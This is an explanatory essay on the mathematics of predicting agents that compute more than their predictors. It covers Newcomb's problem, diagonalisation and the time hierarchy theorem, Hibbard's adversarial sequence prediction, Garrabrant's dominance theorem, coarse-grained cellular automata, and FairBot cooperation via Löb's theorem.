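# Predicting agents that compute more than their predictors: what accuracy is lost, and when stronger logic misleads

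## What does it mean to predict an agent that computes more than you do?

Several problems in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, depend on one program predicting another's choice. Suppose the predictor can run a million steps of computation, but the program it must predict runs for a trillion. If the predictor tried to run the program to see the result, it would have to stop after a millionth of the run. It therefore has to base its prediction on something else, such as a mathematical proof about what the program does or a pattern learned from similar programs.

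The agent is the program that makes the decision. It is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and it eventually finishes. The predictor (called Omega in much of the literature) is also a program, and it must output its forecast before the agent finishes. Each has a budget, which limits the number of computing steps or the length of proofs it may use. Here, "early" means having a small budget and "late" means having a large one, regardless of clock time.

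The predictor may have the agent's complete code and still be uncertain about the output. Suppose that the agent starts from a given hundred-digit number, applies a scrambling rule to it a trillion times, and takes one action if the final number is even and another if it is odd. The predictor knows the starting number and the rule, which fully determine the action without any randomness or outside facts. Yet if the predictor can compute only a million steps, it may be unable to do better than give each action a probability of one half. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. Textbook probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because the theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what they know.

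### Newcomb's problem

How much accuracy a predictor needs depends on the consequences of its forecast. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the version in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, the predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if it forecasts one-boxing.

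| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the forecast is correct with probability p whichever choice the agent makes. An agent that one-boxes finds the million whenever the forecast was right, so its expected payoff is 1,000,000p dollars. An agent that two-boxes gets $1,000 if the forecast was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong, which comes to 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when

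1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, that is, when p > 0.5005.

*Newcomb's paradox*, a worked exercise on a University of Toronto site, reaches the same threshold through a longer derivation and adds that at exactly 50.05% accuracy either choice is worth $500,500 on average. So the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin flip for one-boxing to pay more. At 99% accuracy the one-boxer expects $990,000 and the two-boxer $11,000. The drop from perfect accuracy costs the one-boxer $10,000 on average, but one-boxing still pays far more than two-boxing.

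That tolerance depends on the prizes. The threshold accuracy is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With $900,000 in the transparent box, the threshold would be 95%, and a drop in the predictor's accuracy from 96% to 94% would reverse the ranking.

The phrase "whichever choice the agent makes" also matters, because a predictor can have a good overall record without being able to tell one kind of agent from the other. Suppose a predictor forecasts one-boxing every time without looking at the agent. If 95 agents in 100 do one-box, it is correct 95% of the time, far above the threshold, but every agent would do better to two-box because the million is always there. If p₁ is the accuracy on agents that one-box and p₂ the accuracy on agents that two-box, one-boxing pays more only when p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1.001. For this predictor, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so the sum is exactly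 1.

Not everyone accepts that expected payoffs of this sort should guide the choice. Opponents argue that the money is already in the box or it is not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. Their argument draws on causal decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains lets the probability of an outcome depend on an act only where the dependence is causal, not merely evidential. Nozick supported the causal side with a story when he replied to readers' letters in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes an early, painful death and also a leaning towards scholarship. Nozick argued that it would be absurd for the man to give up an academic career in the hope of making it less likely that he has the gene. Of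 the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Both camps can accept as arithmetic that one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, but this does not settle their dispute.

Nozick also remarked, in passing, that determinism does not entail predictability even in principle, because the laws that fix events might be laws that no program could compute. This difficulty does not arise for agents that are programs and that finish, because anyone with enough steps can run them. The early predictor has too few steps to do so.

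People disagreed about whether a predictor has to run the agent long before anyone spoke of logical time. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that reliably predicting a person's choice between the boxes requires a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the person. He reasoned that the person could base the choice on anything, such as whether the words in a stray memory of summer camp have an odd number of letters in total, so a predictor that gets the choice right must be able to get everything else about the person right too. A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor needs to get only the one choice right, and that this choice may depend on only a small part of the brain. He added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, it would be enough to check whether the person knew and accepted it. The two seem to have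 had different agents in mind, since Wolfgang's objection concerns people who do none of the things Aaronson thought a person could do to make prediction hard.

### Formal systems

A predictor that cannot run the agent may still be able to prove something about it, and what it can prove depends on its axioms. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. For example, a two-line proof of 2 + 0 = 2 starts with the axiom that x + 0 = x for every number x, then substitutes 2 for x.

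Suber points out in *Gödel's Proof* that a formal system of arithmetic has a mechanical test for whether something is a proof, but there is usually no such test for whether a statement has a proof. A predictor with limited compute can therefore verify a short proof it is given, but it may search every proof within its limit without finding one for the statement, and it will not in general know whether a longer search would have succeeded.

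Two formal systems matter most here. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Cockburn (2013), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, lists the five from which it grew:

1. Zero is a number.
2. Every number has an immediate successor, which is also a number.
3. Zero is not the successor of any number.
4. Numbers with equal successors are equal.
5. A set that contains zero, and contains the successor of each of its members, contains every number.

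The modern formal version, Peano arithmetic (PA), adds rules for addition and multiplication and restricts the fifth axiom to properties that its language can express. For example, PA proves that there are infinitely many primes.

The second system is ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Most axiom systems cover a single domain, such as geometry or number theory, but *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) describes ZFC as intended as a foundation for all of mathematics. ZFC proves everything about whole numbers that PA proves, and it also proves facts about infinite sets, such as that no list can contain every real number. From here on, a stronger logic means a formal system that proves everything a given system proves, and more, so ZFC is a stronger logic than PA.

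A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement. A predictor that relied on such a system could find a proof that the agent one-boxes and another that it two-boxes, and neither proof would be a reason to expect that choice.

Arithmetic can express the claim that a formal system is consistent. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains how to encode strings of symbols as numbers, so that statements about language become statements about numbers. The same encoding turns "this program outputs 1 after a trillion steps" into a statement of arithmetic, which is why a system like PA can prove things about agents. For a formal system T, Con(T) is the arithmetic statement that T is consistent. For example, Con(PA) is the statement that no whole number encodes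 a proof in PA of 0 = 1.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements in its own language neither proved nor disproved (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). By his second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, sketches how the second theorem follows from the first. Let T be such a system, Con(T) the statement that T is consistent, and G Gödel's unprovable statement for T. T proves that if T is consistent, then G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent T. So PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a stronger logic than PA.

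Soundness is stricter than consistency. A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements about whole numbers. Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA, for example, produces a consistent system, because PA does not prove Con(PA). But the new system is unsound, because PA is in fact consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, and so the added axiom is false.

### Logical time

In his post *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018), Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory, gives an informal picture that combines budget and strength of axioms. In this picture, one computation is later than another if it depends on the other's result. His first example is a game of chess. A player considers moving her bishop, plays the game forward in her head, finds that she loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on how the imagined game came out, so the real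 game is later in logical time than the imagined one.

His second example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him into town if he promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but is very good at judging whether it is sincere. In Yudkowsky's version, *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016), both parties are selfish and rational, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions. Once in town, a selfish traveller would gain nothing by paying, and he can work this out while still in the desert. If he says yes, he is lying, and the driver sees this in his face and leaves him to die.

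The driver need not be infallible. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), she is right about lies 99% of the time, and Yudkowsky notes that a fairly good reader of faces is enough, as long as the change in the traveller's chance of survival is worth more than $1,000 to him. The arithmetic is similar to that of Newcomb's problem. If the traveller values his life at $1 million and the driver judges payers and non-payers equally well, the kind of traveller who pays does better on average once the driver is right slightly more than 50.02% of the time.

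Demski is interested in how the driver makes the prediction. She (or Ekman) has seen many faces and many outcomes, and relies on the resemblance between this traveller's computation and others she has met, rather than simulating his thinking up to the cash machine. On Demski's account, the resemblance rests on a fact much earlier in logical time, which governs how expressions and behaviour go together. The traveller can still think during the car ride. In a comment on the post, dranorter, a reader who recalls the example that first prompted the term, says this is part of the traveller's difficulty, because he must show both that he now intends to pay and that thinking it over on the road will not change his mind.

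Demski offers all this as an aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. He does not want anyone to define logical time formally, and says it adds nothing formal to whatever account one has of cause and effect among logical facts. He does give a toy model, in which a machine proves theorems one after another, shortest proofs first, and a statement's time is the point at which its proof appears. Statements with short proofs therefore come earlier than those with only long proofs.

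In the toy model, time has two dimensions: the length of the computation or proof, and the strength of the logic. Strength matters because a stronger system may have a short proof of something that a weaker system can prove only at great length, or not at all. In Demski's puzzle case, the two dimensions put the agent and its predictor in opposite orders. The agent has a weak logic but can consult proofs of any length, which makes it late in length. The predictor uses only short proofs in a stronger logic, which makes it early in length and late in strength. By the agent's own axioms, the predictor came first and nothing the agent does can influence the forecast. An outside observer can see that the forecast does track the decision, and that an agent that acted as though it controlled the forecast could end up better off. Demski thinks the two dimensions merge for logical inductors, which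 are algorithms that assign probabilities to logical statements and refine them over time. Other problems arise once an agent can compute enough to work out the prediction and respond to it.

Near the end of the post, Demski argues that an early predictor of a late agent must give up some accuracy, because a prediction that relies on anything other than running the computation "has some chance of failure". He infers that the late agent always adds a small amount of information, even when the forecast of its action is highly reliable. He also warns that "using a stronger logic to make predictions runs the risk of introducing inconsistencies". He suggests that people forget this because they are used to assuming that one can easily add axioms to a consistent system and get a stronger one.

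A deterministic agent's behavior is fixed, so the "chance" of failure in the first claim must mean either the predictor's uncertainty about a single case or its error rate over many agents, and these can differ. The first claim also covers every method short of running the agent, including proofs, so a single method that could not fail would refute it. The second claim is about inconsistency, but a consistent formal system can also mislead a predictor if it is unsound. Such a system proves falsehoods, and some of them may be about what an agent will do.

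## Can any cheap method predict every agent?

Demski's first claim covers every method short of running the agent. Logicians can prove a narrower claim, that for any predictor with a fixed limit on computation, some agent does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. They prove it by constructing such an agent, using a technique called diagonalisation, after Georg Cantor's 1891 argument that no list can contain every real number.

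Take any predictor that reads an agent's code and outputs either "one-boxing" or "two-boxing" within T steps. The contrary agent goes through three stages:

1. It writes out a copy of its own code.
2. It runs the predictor on that copy until the forecast appears.
3. It two-boxes if the forecast is one-boxing, and one-boxes if the forecast is two-boxing.

In the first stage, the code can reproduce itself without containing a full copy of itself. Programmers do this by storing a text with a gap in it and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of that text. Carrying out the instruction produces the whole program.

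The predictor reads the contrary agent's code and makes a forecast. The agent has run the same program on the same input, so it gets the same forecast and does the opposite. It two-boxes if the forecast is one-boxing and one-boxes if the forecast is two-boxing, so the forecast is wrong either way. If the predictor runs out of steps, it makes no forecast.

This result holds however the predictor works. If the predictor searches for proofs or compares the agent with similar programs, the agent runs the same search or comparison. Reversing the forecast at the last moment doesn't help, because the agent runs the whole predictor, including the reversal. A predictor that tosses coins can sometimes be right, but its accuracy is still at most one half against an agent that computes which forecast is more likely and does the opposite.

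The agent needs some steps to write out its code, T steps to run the predictor and a few more to reverse the answer. If T is a million and writing out the code takes ten thousand steps, the agent finishes in about 1,010,000 steps. So an agent can defeat a predictor using only slightly more steps than the predictor does, if the predictor runs at full speed inside the agent. An agent that had to interpret the predictor's code line by line would need more.

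The time hierarchy theorem extends the argument from one decision to a range of inputs. According to the theorem, a program with appreciably more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. The usual proof describes a slow program that takes the code of any fast program as input, runs the fast program on that code for the permitted number of steps, and outputs the opposite answer. Every fast program therefore disagrees with the slow one on at least one input.

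Aaronson (2013) argued in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that this theorem gives people little of the protection from prediction they sometimes hope for, because it is close to tight. For long enough inputs, some program that takes n^2.0001 steps on an input of length n can simulate any program that takes n² steps. So Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob to predict him. A predictor with a budget of 1,100,000 steps can predict the contrary agent above, which takes 1,010,000 steps, by running it. That predictor has a contrary agent of its own, which a predictor with a still larger budget can run, and so on.

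Alice must also keep her forecast from Bob until he has acted. Aaronson suggests that she put it in a sealed envelope, or publish it in encrypted form and release the key afterwards. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem serves the same purpose. But an agent that can run the predictor can work out what is in the box without opening it.

### One agent against every predictor

Diagonalisation proves that every low-compute predictor gets some agent wrong, but it doesn't follow that some agent defeats every such predictor. For a single choice between one box and two, no such agent exists. Consider two predictors that ignore the agent's code, one of which always forecasts one-boxing and the other two-boxing. For any agent, including a contrary one, one of them is right. Some low-compute program therefore predicts any single decision correctly, although nobody can tell in advance which of the two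 to trust.

The halting problem has the same form. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but we can often prove that a particular program stops.

Philosophers argued over this distinction in the 1960s, with people in place of programs. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a chooser for whom proving the predictor wrong is worth more than the whole difference between the best and worst options. He called such choosers contrapredictive, and thought the condition common in cards, business, love and war. His argument assumes that the chooser is rational and able to take any of the options, is contrapredictive, and knows the predictor's information and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose. Suppose the information correctly implies that the chooser will take option A. The chooser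 would work this out and take another option, so the implication would be false. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false forecast or none.

A chooser who cannot repeat the predictor's reasoning could choose at random instead. If the choice is fair among n options, the predictor will be right one time in n, whereas it would never be right about a chooser who could repeat its reasoning and defy the result. But choosing at random is harder than it looks. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked and guessed each key from the few before it. It was regularly right about 70% of the time, even though many of those people presumably thought they were being unpredictable.

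In 1966 Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the argument has a hidden premise, which they called the Compatibility Premise: the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure matters only if it didn't simply run out of time, and the chooser is certain to defy the prediction only with enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does. If each works by running the other's reasoning, each needs more steps than the other takes, so they can't both finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept the premise.

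Without the premise, the outcome depends on who has more time. If the predictor finishes and the chooser does not, the chooser has no forecast to defy, and the forecast can be right. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser who delays the decision for as long as it takes to outdo any predictor. They answered that if a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and when the two meet, neither ever stops. The chooser then never decides, so there is no decision to forecast.

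Scriven's critics accepted that for any possible predictor there is some possible chooser it cannot predict. They denied that there is a possible chooser no possible predictor can predict, and they took Scriven to be arguing for this second claim. His text leaves some doubt about that. He considered the objection that somebody who knew more could always predict the chooser, and replied by comparing his result with Gödel's first theorem, where a stronger system may prove the formula that a weaker one missed but always misses another. On that comparison, each gain in knowledge makes some choices predictable and leaves others unpredictable, which is close to the claim his critics accepted.

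Their reply is less reassuring than it might seem for a predictor with a small, fixed budget. They were asking whether a person could be unpredictable in principle, so they could give the predictor as much calculation as it needed. An early predictor of a late agent starts on the losing side of their comparison, because the agent has time to finish the predictor's calculation but not vice versa.

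In one kind of case, extra time does not help the predictor. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a simple box that flashes a red light when given the forecast "green" and a green light when given "red". A predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the box cannot be right about it, however much information or computing power it has. The relative speed of the two parties matters with Scriven's chooser, which has to calculate the forecast itself, but not with this box, which is given the forecast.

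Ismael explains this by the causal order. The forecast is one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor would have to predict its own forecast before making it. An onlooker who keeps quiet can be sure of red once the predictor has announced "green". In Newcomb's problem, if the box meant for the million were transparent, a tiny agent could look inside and do the opposite of what was predicted. If the box is opaque, an agent can reliably defy the forecast only if it has enough steps to work out what the forecast is.

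### When neither side has the other's code

The contrary agent contains a copy of the predictor, and Scriven's chooser knows everything the predictor knows. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* instead studies a game in which a predictor and an evader can use each other's past outputs but have no access to each other's code. In each round, both output a 0 or a 1. The predictor wins if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins.

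Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that is right every time from some round onwards against any evader within the limit. Before round n + 1, the predictor runs every evader program of length n or less for the permitted number of steps, giving each one the predictor's past forecasts. It discards programs whose output doesn't match the real evader's moves so far, then takes the first remaining program and forecasts the next digit that program outputs. The real evader's program eventually joins the list. After a certain round, each wrong program ahead of it can cause at most one more error, because that error removes it from the list, so the total number of errors is finite. Reversing the predictor's output gives an evader that eventually defeats every predictor within the same limit.

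In a sense, one method can learn to predict every agent, but it takes a lot of computation. Hibbard's procedure needs enough steps to run all possible opponents. If we count programs as strings of binary digits, more than two billion have length 30 or less, and each extra digit doubles the number. When one side has the other's code, a slight advantage in steps is enough to predict it.

He gives a similar warning about predicting sequences that do not react to the forecasts. Suppose the limit is 2ⁿ steps for computing the nth digit. By n = 400 this exceeds 10^120, the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of the maximum number of elementary operations the universe can have performed in its history. A predictor built for this limit could eventually learn any sequence the universe could produce, but running it would take more computation than the universe could perform.

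Hibbard ran software experiments to test whether the side with more computation also wins at a modest scale. Each side used a lookup table to record what its opponent did after particular patterns of play, and the table's size represented that side's computing resources. The tables normally started out equal, then a side's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Other settings controlled how fast the total resources grew and how often the program inserted a random move to keep the runs from all coming out alike. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the resources and kept them. With more frequent random moves, the game became stable and neither side could take everything.

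Hibbard describes these outcomes in words and gives no figures for table sizes, numbers of runs or win rates. His rules also give resources to the winner, so an early lead tends to grow. The experiments are therefore fair evidence that such a contest is unstable, but little evidence of how much accuracy a predictor loses when its opponent has, say, twice its budget. The random moves had the expected effect, since a side that chooses truly at random wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. A side that uses a pseudorandom rule, which only looks random, loses that protection against an opponent with enough computing power to work out the rule.

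### What a slightly larger budget buys

A predictor that uses little computation can fail simply because an agent is hard to compute, even if the agent doesn't try to defy predictions. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of the logical inductor, proved a theorem about this case for predictors that forecast a long sequence of binary digits one at a time and may toss a coin when they cannot determine the next digit.

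Let f(n) be a number of steps allowed for the nth digit. A predictor runs in time O(f(n)) if it never needs more than some fixed multiple of f(n), such as 3f(n) or 500f(n). For a predictor s, let P(s, n) be the probability that it gets all of the first n digits right. A predictor L dominates s if, for some constant C,

P(s, n) ≤ C · P(L, n) for all large enough n.

In other words, s may be better than L, but only by a bounded factor. Garrabrant showed that there is not always a predictor that runs in time O(f(n)) and dominates every other predictor with that time bound.

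His proof uses a sequence whose digits vary in difficulty. Let g(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n, so that g(5) = 0, g(6) = 1 and g(16) = 4. The nth digit takes f(n) · g(n) steps to compute, and with fewer steps no method can predict it better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that such a sequence exists. Suppose L can spend 3f(n) steps on the nth digit. It can compute every digit for which g(n) is 3 or less, but has to guess at the multiples of 16. A rival that spends 4f(n) steps also runs in time O(f(n)), as L does, but has to guess only at the multiples of 32.

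Among the first 1,000 digits, L has to guess 62 times and the rival 31 times. The probability of guessing correctly every time is 2⁻⁶² for L and 2⁻³¹ for the rival, about two billion times greater. This ratio doubles with every additional 32 digits, so it eventually exceeds any constant C. Giving L a larger multiple of f(n) does not help, because the same argument applies to a rival with the next multiple up.

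The figure of two billion is so large because it comes from requiring a perfect record over a long sequence. Digit by digit, L is right about 96.9% of the time and its rival about 98.4%. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, one-boxing pays more once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so the difference would hardly matter. The theorem also leaves open whether a predictor with f(n) steps could dominate every predictor whose budget becomes negligible beside f(n) as n grows, and Garrabrant looked for one that could.

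### Whether a stronger agent would bother

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, discussed a series of Newcomb's problems in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Demski supposed that the agent and the predictor have each other's code and that both have time to think before the first round. He thought the predictor could then do well from the start by learning from similar computations.

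Kosoy objected that these assumptions conflict, because an agent much more powerful than the predictor can diagonalise against it and ensure that its predictions are wrong. She also asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors in succession, and she sketched a learning agent that could come to cooperate with a predictor in this way.

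Demski agreed that the agent can diagonalise, and that it would be unpredictable if it did. But it can also refrain, and in this problem it has no particular motive to be contrary, so the predictor has no particular reason to expect the agent to diagonalise.

The payoffs support his point about motive. A contrary agent gets $1,001,000 if the forecast is one-boxing and nothing if the forecast is two-boxing. If the predictor cannot tell what the agent will do and is equally likely to make either forecast, the contrary agent gets $500,500 on average, while an agent that the predictor can recognise as a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it is in doubt, the contrary agent gets nothing. An agent that cares about money might well take both boxes after working out that the million is there, but it would never take only the opaque box when it knew that box was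 empty, as a contrary agent does whenever the forecast is two-boxing.

Kosoy's objection rules out any guarantee of accurate predictions about every stronger agent. Demski needs to assume only that the agents a predictor actually meets are mostly not contrary, or that the predictor can tell which ones are. This assumption is about the agents and their aims, so no theorem about computing time can settle it. It would be a poor assumption in poker, where a player gains directly from being misread.

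### Coarse facts about a process too long to run

A predictor that cannot follow an agent's computation in detail may still be able to predict some facts about its outcome. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255.

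Some of these rules produce patterns that look random. Stephen Wolfram proposed that many of the 256 rules are computationally irreducible, which means that finding the state after a million steps takes a million steps of computation or an equivalent amount of work. If an agent decided by running such a rule, an early predictor would seem unable to work out its decision.

Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out that an observer seldom needs to know every cell. Their method, coarse-graining, groups the cells into blocks of N and translates each block into a single symbol, which throws some of the detail away. They then look for a second automaton that runs on the symbols and keeps step with the first. If A is the update rule of the original automaton, B that of the second, C the translation and a the starting row, the condition is

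C(A^(N·t) a) = B^t C(a) for every a and t.

So for every starting row, running the original automaton for N·t steps and then translating must give exactly the same result as translating first and running the second automaton for t steps. A computer can check a proposed translation by running every possible row of 3N cells for N steps, which means 512 rows when N = 3.

Rule 146 is a good example. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, a very simple rule under which a block is black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black one step before.

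Working backwards shows why. Suppose three adjacent cells are black now. If the middle cell had been white one step earlier, it would have turned black only if exactly one of its neighbours was black. But that neighbour would then have turned white, because it had a white cell beside it, and it is black now. So the middle cell was already black, and it could stay black only if both its neighbours were black. Those neighbours also stayed black, so their outer neighbours must have been black too. Three adjacent black cells therefore always come from five one step earlier, which come from seven the step before that, and so on back to the start.

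An agent could run rule 146 for a million steps and one-box only if three particular cells all end up black. Computing those three cells directly takes about a trillion cell updates. A predictor can instead check whether the 2,000,003 cells around them were all black at the start, stopping at the first white one. Its forecast is never wrong, even though it doesn't run the agent. From a random start, the right forecast is almost always two-boxing. This shortcut would not be enough if the agent decided by the colour of a single cell.

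Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with each one's mirror image, the version with its colours exchanged and the version with both changes. The physicists did not know whether they had failed because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason. Apparent complexity does not seem to be the whole explanation, since they class rule 154 among the rules with simple behaviour.

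A success among the 240 does not always make the rule predictable, however, because the second automaton may be as hard to predict as the first. In that case, as when rule 105 turns into rule 150, the only gain is a smaller computation of the same kind. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, because it can carry out any computation. They found a predictable coarse version of it, but a trivial one. The five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white can be present at the start but never appears afterwards, so its absence is easy to predict. For most of the other rules that look complex, nobody had proved irreducibility.

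Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, goes further and argues that the probability of finding a coarse description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger. This makes it likely that something about a given computation is predictable, but what is predictable may not include the agent's decision.

Israeli and Goldenfeld built an automaton that shows the difference. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits with little computation. An early predictor could easily predict an agent that chose its boxes by the digits. Wolfgang had similar people in mind when he objected that a choice may depend on only a small part of the brain. If the agent chose by the letters,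 the predictor would again have to look for a shortcut through rule 110.

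## How can a short proof settle what a long computation will do?

Consider a program that sets a counter to 0, adds 1 until the counter reaches 10^100, and then outputs 1. Nobody can run it to the end. A machine making a billion billion additions a second would need about 10^82 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Yet a few lines are enough to prove what the program outputs:

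1. The counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 in each round.
2. By induction, it reaches every whole number up to 10^100.
3. When it reaches 10^100, the program leaves the loop and outputs 1.

Induction is the last of the five Peano axioms, and in this proof one use of it replaces 10^100 rounds of counting.

A fully formal version is longer, but its length hardly depends on how far the program counts. A proof of fixed length can show that, for every n, the program that counts to n outputs 1. Applying this result to 10^100 adds little more than the symbols needed to write the number. In textbook PA, the numeral for 5 is a zero with five successor marks, so the numeral for 10^100 would need 10^100 marks. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, instead assumes binary numerals, in which 10^100 takes 333 digits and 10^200 takes 665. He also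 measures proofs in characters rather than lines, because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store.

### Copying out every step

PA can also prove a program's output by writing out its run. Each line of the proof records the program's state after one more step, and follows from the previous line by the program's rules. Every program that finishes therefore has at least this proof of its output.

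*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (LaVictoire, 2015) puts the length of the proof at some constant times N for a program that runs for N steps. A commenter on the post pointed out that this counts statements, whereas the work of checking a proof depends on the number of symbols. After t steps, a program may have written t symbols into its memory, and a line that describes its state has to include them all. Over N steps this can add up to about N²/2 symbols, or 500 billion for a program that runs for a million steps. Getting from one such line to the next may take several further lines of proof. The commenter was not sure of the exact growth rate but would have been surprised if it were not polynomial, which means that some fixed power of N limits the length.

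The counting program stores only its counter, so each line of its step-by-step proof needs at most a few hundred digits, but the proof has more than 10^100 lines. The short proof establishes the same fact from the same axioms, and it is the only one of the two short enough for a predictor to use.

Demski's first claim, that any prediction not made by running the computation has some chance of failure, does not hold for this program. A predictor can check the short proof without running the program, and its forecast will then be wrong only if it made a mistake in checking or if PA is inconsistent, since PA can also prove the true output by tracing the program's steps. One could count those two possibilities as a "chance of failure", but a machine that runs the program can also make mistakes, and it has far more opportunities to do so in 10^100 steps than a predictor has in checking a few pages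 of proof.

### Two programs that wait for a proof

The counting program does not respond to predictions, but an agent may decide what to do by predicting its predictor, whose own decision depends on a prediction of the agent. Logicians study this case through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects. In Critch's version, both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code before they choose.

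In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so no other program can take advantage of it. But if somebody adds a comment to the code of one copy, it and an unchanged copy will defect against each other.

FairBot chooses its move based on what its opponent will do, not how the opponent's code is written. It searches all proofs up to k characters long for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and other authors call it DupocBot. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

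FairBot is both a predictor and an agent, because it forecasts its opponent and then acts on the forecast. When two FairBots with the same limit meet, neither can forecast the other by running it. Suppose the limit is 1,000 bits, or about 150 characters of text. Each FairBot may then have to check about 2 × 10^301 strings of that length or shorter, far more than the 10^120 operations that Lloyd estimated for the whole history of the universe. Even unlimited time would not help, because each FairBot would be running a program that was running it, the regress that Lewis and Richardson described.

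The two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Most people expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer for a valid reason. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and about 95% predicted defection after some five minutes of discussion.

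### Löb's theorem

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ be the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in PA. Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove this formula only when it can also prove φ, even though the formula only expresses trust in PA's own proofs. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

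Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. The statement "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove 0 = 1.

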